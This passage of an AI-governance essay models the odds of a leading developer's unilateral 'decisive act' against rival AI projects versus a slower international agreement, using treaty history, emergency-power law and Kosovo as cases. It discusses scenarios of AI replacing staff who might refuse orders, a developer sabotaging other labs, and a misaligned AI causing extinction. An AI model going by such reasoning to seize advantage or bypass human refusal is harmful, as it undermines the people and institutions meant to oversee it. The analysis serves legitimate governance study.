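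## When legitimacy outweighs a large lead or a fast takeoff

A joint process takes time, and a developer only a few months ahead of its rivals may not have enough. People who think legitimacy rules out a decisive act often argue as if the size of the lead made no difference. A simple model helps check whether it matters, though the model is only an illustration and its inputs are guesses.

### A model of the two routes

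A decisive act has to get through four steps. Others may stop it beforehand, with probability *q*. If they don't, the implementers comply with probability *e*, and the technology then works with probability *t*. Finally, others may undo the result, with probability *b*. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps went well, so the chance of success is

*S* = (1 − *q*) × *e* × *t* × (1 − *b*).

For the joint process, suppose that governments have a steady chance of reaching agreement, at a yearly rate *k*, and that the leader can afford to wait only as long as its lead of *T* years. If an agreement, once reached, holds with probability *h*, the chance of success is

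*h* × (1 − exp(−*kT*)).

Legitimacy affects the act mainly through *e* and *b*. Staff may refuse an order they think nobody had the right to give, and other countries may refuse to help keep the result in place. Legitimacy affects *q* less, because rivals attack mostly out of fear.

In this example, an act that many people resist has *q* = 0.3, *e* = 0.6, *t* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.4. For an act that few people resist, *e* rises to 0.95 and *b* falls to 0.1. The joint process has *k* = 0.15 and *h* = 0.7.

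| Chance of success | Six-month lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Joint process | 5% | 18% |
| Act that many people resist | 18% | 18% |
| Act that few people resist | 42% | 42% |

With a two-year lead, the joint process does about as well as the act that many people resist. It would need a lead of about six years to match the act that few people resist.

The value of *k* implies that an agreement takes almost seven years on average, which is slow but not absurd. Of the about fifty treaties listed in Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, the 21 that are not mainly about intellectual property took an average of 3.4 years to take effect after signing, although half took less than two. These figures exclude the time spent negotiating. Frightened governments can move faster. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, American, British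 and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to ban all but underground nuclear tests, and the ban took effect in October. But governments had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s.

The value of *h* may be too high. In *Most existing international treaties do not work*, Poirier and Hoffman combined the research on treaties' effects and found that most treaties had failed to produce the intended results, except in trade and finance. They think enforcement could help, and most proposals for an AI treaty include it. Even successful treaties end. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which was supposed to last indefinitely, but the United States left it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. That treaty lasted about three decades, which might be long enough for researchers to learn how to control a superintelligence. If *h* were only 0.3, though,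 the joint process would have an 8% chance with a two-year lead.

Current leads are much closer to six months than to two years. The research institute Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted a researcher in September who called the gap "narrow and fragile". *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that it could grow to nine months. Epoch AI also found that the best models anyone can download have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. These figures compare released models, so a company with a much stronger unreleased system would be further ahead. Its lead over the next American company could also be shorter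 than its lead over Chinese companies.

With a lead of seven to nine months, the joint process has a 6 or 7% chance of success. On these guesses, an act is more likely to succeed than the joint process, even if many people resist it. This doesn't mean that anyone could carry one out today, because a *t* of 0.7 assumes an AI that usually does what such an act requires.

### When legitimacy would decide the matter at any lead

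As the lead shrinks towards zero, the joint process's chance of success does too, but the act's chance need not. The joint process can therefore be more likely to succeed at every lead only if *S* is close to zero, which means that a lack of legitimacy would have to work almost as a veto. With the other figures for the act that many people resist, *e* would have to be below 17% for a six-month lead and below 3% for a one-month lead.

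A near-veto is more plausible than it sounds. In the earlier example of an act that needed fifty people, *e* was 8%, which makes *S* about 2%. The joint process is then more likely to succeed if the lead is longer than about three months.

Once AI did most of their work, *e* rose to 77%. That raises *S* to 23%, and the joint process would need a lead of more than two and a half years, even though nobody's opinion of the act has changed.

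### What a failed act costs

Whether to attempt an act depends on the damage from failure as well as the chance of success, *S*, because failure could leave the world worse off than before. Let *V* be the value of success and *D* the damage from failure, both compared with waiting. The act is worse than waiting if (1 − *S*) × *D* is greater than *S* × *V*, or equivalently, if *D*/*V* is greater than *S*/(1 − *S*). This threshold is about 0.21 for the act that many people resist and 0.72 for the one that few people resist.

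Suppose that success would remove a 30% risk of human extinction, but failure would raise the risk, for example by starting a nuclear war or making rivals race harder. The act that many people resist is worse than waiting if failure would raise the risk by more than about 6 percentage points. The other act is worse than waiting only if failure would raise it by more than about 22 points. If the increase is between 6 and 22 points, legitimacy alone determines whether acting is better than waiting, regardless of the length of the lead.

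These thresholds make the act too easy to justify when a joint process is also possible. With a six-month lead, they fall to about 0.15 and 0.63, because acting gives up a 5% chance of agreement. These figures assume that a failed joint process does no damage, which is not quite right, since a rival that secretly broke a treaty could overtake everyone who kept it.

Legitimacy therefore favours the joint process at every lead and speed only if it comes close to a veto, or if failed acts do a lot of damage compared with the good that success would do. The second condition is more plausible, because AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation an act needs, but it would not make a nuclear-armed rival react less strongly to a failed attack.

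The most damaging failure would be an AI with aims of its own. It could cause extinction, which would make *D* larger than *V*. In the example, success removes a 30% risk of extinction, while this kind of failure would eliminate the 70% chance of survival that already existed. Making implementers more compliant makes such failures more likely. When *e* rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the chance that the act goes ahead with technology that does not work rises from 13% to 20%. Engineers who refuse an order may prevent a success, but they sometimes prevent the release of a faulty AI.

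### How the lead, takeoff speed and the offence–defence balance change the inputs

The model holds *S* fixed as the lead grows, but in reality a longer lead would help both routes. Governments would have more time to agree, and the leader would have a more capable AI relative to everyone else's, which could replace more of the people who might refuse and keep others from rebuilding. The effect of a longer lead on *q* is unclear, because rivals would have longer to notice the danger but be less able to do anything about it. If the lead were so long that nobody could stop, refuse or undo the act, the act's chance of success would equal *t* and the joint process's would approach *h*. The choice would then depend on whether a treaty was more reliable than an AI.

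A faster takeoff favours the act more clearly. In the earlier example, monthly doubling turned a six-month lead into a 64-fold advantage, but diplomacy and legislation do not speed up to match. Rivals also have less time to see what is coming. The main drawback is that developers have less time to find faults in their AI, so *t* may fall.

People often treat a large lead and a fast takeoff as two versions of the same argument for a decisive act. They have different effects on the alternative, though, since a lead of several years would also leave time to negotiate. The act has its greatest advantage when the leader is only months ahead and progress is so fast that those months are worth a great deal:

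| Situation | *q* | *e* | *t* | *b* | Lead | Act | Joint process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 5 years | 13% | 37% |
| Fast takeoff, few people needed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3 months | 40% | 3% |
| Fast takeoff, fifty people needed | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3 months | 4% | 3% |

The effect of the offence–defence balance is harder to predict. If attacking is easy, the leader is more likely to succeed in disabling other projects, but they can also disable the leader's project first, and a failed act is more likely to bring a damaging counterattack. If defending is easy, the act is less likely to work but also less necessary, so *V* falls and the leader can wait beyond the end of its lead. But a country that broke a treaty would also be harder to stop, which lowers *h*.

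An actor might also negotiate first and keep the act in reserve. Suppose the leader has two years and could carry out the act that few people resist. If it acts only after talks fail, its overall chance of success is 49%, compared with 42% from acting at once. But if rivals discover the plan, and this halves *k* and raises *q* to 0.5, the overall chance falls to 36%. That is still better than negotiating without a reserve plan, but worse than acting at once. A plan to use force helps a negotiator most if it stays secret, and such secrecy is a poor basis for an agreement that depends on inspections.

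### Whether technical ability can replace political ability

The model allows a limited version of the trade-off between technical and political ability that a commenter on Critch's earlier essay described. To keep *S* at 18% while *e* falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the actor has to raise *t* from 0.7 to 0.84. If *e* falls below 0.42, even technology that never fails can't keep *S* at 18%. A more reliable AI doesn't help an actor whose staff won't switch it on. Technical ability can compensate for a lack of consent only by making consent unnecessary, as when AI takes over the staff's work.

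Political ability can replace technical ability more easily than the reverse, since governments that agree to restrict chips do not need a superhuman AI. The same commenter also noted that weaker and less general systems are easier to test and align, so developers should use the weakest one that can do the job. An actor with willing partners can leave more of the job to people and use a weaker AI. Political support therefore raises *t* as well as *e*. Technical ability does little to make an act more acceptable and may make it more frightening.

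### Kosoy's objection about slow takeoff

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agreed with critics that plans for forcible acts look hostile and could provoke attacks. But Kosoy objected that the critics tend to assume a slow takeoff with several competing developers, and recommend solutions that work only in that scenario. They would need a different answer for a takeoff so fast that one developer ends up in control, particularly if that developer can align its AI but cannot get a multinational project started.

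The table supports this objection, because the joint process has only a 3% chance in either of the fast-takeoff cases. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* made the related point that people who favour a decisive act usually picture a world in which most institutions are not worried about AI. Telling them that stopping it is the UN's job does not help if they cannot persuade the UN to care. Another commenter thought that many advocates would accept that *S* is low but believe that regulation is even less likely to work.

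Kosoy's own answer was a set of public commitments. The developer would promise that nobody would predictably regret supporting it or failing to oppose it. It would obey international law, and local law where the two are consistent, but could break any law if absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. For instance, it could sabotage a laboratory that was about to build an AI that would kill millions, if neither persuasion nor the authorities could stop the laboratory in time. It would use superhuman persuasion only to make valid arguments for valid conclusions.

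These promises would make an act less threatening to most people, but the developer would decide for itself when the exception applied, so a laboratory whose work the developer considered dangerous would have little reason to feel reassured.

Another participant asked what evidence could show in advance that takeoff would be fast enough for one developer to take control. Kosoy replied that the developer would not have to know this, only that its AI was aligned. Knowing its AI is aligned may be enough for an actor that mostly obeys the law and distributes cures for diseases, but not for one about to attack, because the attack could be disastrous if takeoff is slow.

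The model gives a rough idea of how confident the actor would have to be in a fast takeoff before attacking. Suppose that a fast takeoff means a six-month lead and an act that few people can resist, while a slow one means a two-year lead and an act that many resist. If failure did no damage, the actor should attack even if it thought a fast takeoff only 2% likely. If the damage from failure were 30% of the value of success, the actor would have to be at least 57% confident, and if it were half the value of success, at least 85%. Researchers disagree so much about takeoff speed that an actor would have trouble justifying that much confidence to anyone else.

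The participant who asked about evidence also suggested choosing an act that works if takeoff is fast and otherwise fails harmlessly. This is a good test for any proposal, because the less damage a failure would do, the less confidence is needed before acting. Curing diseases would pass the test, but attacking a rival's data centres would not, because the rival would know about the attempt even if it failed.

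### Authority given in advance

If governments cannot negotiate during an emergency, they could agree beforehand on what to do in one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes building an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. That authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states. The switch could have several levels, depending on how long the halt would last and which activities would have to stop. Countries would only have to agree that they should be able to order a halt, even if they disagree about whether one is needed now.

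Negotiating before the emergency means that less has to be done in the short window. With *k* at 0.15, five years of early negotiation would give the joint process a 37% chance, even if the leader then had only weeks to spare. But governments that see no emergency may negotiate more slowly. The commenter who described the ability trade-off expected a shock to change politicians' priorities without making them wiser, and thought prepared people would benefit. For example, someone who had lined up regulators, factories and trial designs before COVID-19 would have got a vaccine approved sooner.

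In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch also wanted humanity to have the means to destroy hardware running an out-of-control AI, and objected only to AI developers planning to build those means.

The hardest part is deciding what should trigger the authority. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which any developer that used more than a set amount of computation to train a model would face audits. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause the project if the risks were unacceptable. Inspectors can measure computation fairly objectively, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Some researchers the paper cites want governments to revise the threshold every couple of months as algorithms improve.

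Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but Scholefield and colleagues describe them as immature. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can alter the results, and a model that answers biology questions correctly may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Such tests would also produce many false alarms. Suppose inspectors test a hundred projects, one of which is dangerous. If the test catches 90% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, about 85% of its alarms are false. A positive result would justify pausing a project to investigate further, but not bombing it.

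Leaders can also misuse authority granted in advance. In August 1964, Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia after reports of two attacks on American ships, the second of which almost certainly never happened. Johnson used that authority to fight a major war. In September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible for that month's attacks. Presidents have relied on this law ever since, including against the Islamic State, which by 2014 was fighting al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks. An actor with an AI far better than anyone else's could produce convincing evidence that the event triggering its authority had occurred, and few outsiders could check it.

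The opposite failure is that nobody uses the authority. The African Union's founding treaty lets the organisation intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, so every member has consented in advance. In December 2015, its security council approved 5,000 troops to protect civilians in Burundi and threatened to send them without the government's permission. Burundi objected, and the following month the other heads of state decided not to send them. A country whose AI project met the agreed conditions for intervention might object just as strongly.

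### Emergency powers that expire

A government without advance authority could use temporary powers to halt AI development at home while it sought an agreement. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could stop its own developers first, then use its lead to negotiate an international halt. Stopping would be a large sacrifice, which would help convince others that it took the danger seriously. If this raised *k* from 0.15 to 0.5, a seven-month lead would give the joint process about the same chance as two years do now. The plan requires domestic authority but no attack on anyone. But if the talks failed, the United States would have used up its lead. Barnett and Scher also accept that with a small lead, it would have to stop at the same time as China.

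How an emergency power ends determines how easily leaders can abuse it. Under a 1976 American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which presidents routinely do. Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran lasted more than four decades. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling made such votes ineffective without the president's signature, so Congress now usually needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Britain's emergency law on COVID-19 worked better. Its main temporary powers were due to end after two years, members of parliament could vote every six months on whether to keep them, and most of the remaining ones lapsed on schedule in March 2022.

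A halt on AI should therefore end unless a legislature votes to continue it, so that a leader who wants to keep the power has to win a vote. The same idea can work between countries. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a fixed time limit followed by a conference at which the members vote on an extension. Everyone can tell when the period is over, which is not true of a condition such as "when AI is safe". But developers who expect the limits to end could prepare to race as soon as that happens, and lobbyists can organise around the date. Finke recommends using the fixed period to set up an organisation that would decide on better conditions for lifting the limits.

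Finke would also let countries withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, because builders have completed a leading data centre in about that time. Others may dispute whether the circumstances are extraordinary. The United Nations, for instance, does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An expiry date on emergency powers is much less useful for a decisive act than for a halt, because any computers the government destroyed would still be gone when the powers expired. If the government used the emergency to gain a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could make it give up its powers on the agreed date. Emergency authority that covers only reversible measures, and does not let any project pull further ahead, would be harder to turn into permanent rule.

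### Approval afterwards

The remaining possibility is to act first and ask for approval later, which is close to what NATO did in Kosovo. In March 1999, it began bombing Yugoslavia to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanian population, without asking the Security Council for authorisation that Russia and China would have vetoed. Two days later, the Council rejected a Russian draft resolution condemning the bombing by twelve votes to three. The war ended in June after 78 days, and the Council then authorised an international administration and peacekeeping force for Kosovo.

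An independent commission of experts, set up on the initiative of the Swedish prime minister, concluded in 2000 that the war had been "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it. The commission thought it legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and because it freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression. The panel was respected, but neither Serbia nor Russia accepted its judgement. The Council's resolution in June 1999 dealt with Kosovo's future and did not approve the bombing.

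A defender of the decisive act could still argue that Kosovo shows an intervention can succeed without authorisation at the start. The peacekeepers got their mandate, and many countries that had criticised the war cooperated with them. But NATO was a group of nineteen governments, and it handed much of the administration to the United Nations. The danger was also visible beforehand, since journalists had reported massacres and hundreds of thousands of people had fled. An actor that destroyed an AI project, by contrast, would be seeking approval for preventing a harm that never occurred.

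To make that case honestly, the actor would have to preserve the evidence, for example by copying the other project's models and training records before disabling the computers. Independent experts could then examine the copies and judge whether the danger was real, whereas people would have to take the actor's word for it if it had melted the chips and everything stored with them.

Approval afterwards also comes too late to affect some of the model's inputs. It can lower *b*, because other countries are more willing to maintain a result that a recognised body has accepted. But it raises *e* only if the implementers expect it when they receive the order, and they would be risking prison on a guess about a future vote. That risk may be a useful deterrent, since people would take it more readily when they believe the evidence is strong.

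Abraham Lincoln's conduct at the start of the American Civil War is a better model than Kosovo in one respect, because he later sought approval from legislators who could have refused it. In April and May 1861, with Congress out of session, he expanded the army, blockaded southern ports and suspended the right to challenge detention in court. He reported these measures in July to Congress, which approved the military ones in August but did not authorise the suspension until 1863. However, Lincoln had chosen the date of the session himself, which gave him eleven weeks to take steps that Congress could hardly reverse.

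A decisive act could leave whoever was supposed to judge it unable to reverse it. If the actor had disabled every rival's AI and controlled the only advanced system left, a legislature that voted against the act could not restore the earlier situation and might be afraid to try. If the actor got away with it, other leaders could also cite it as a precedent, as Vladimir Putin cited NATO's unauthorised bombing of Yugoslavia when he announced the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.
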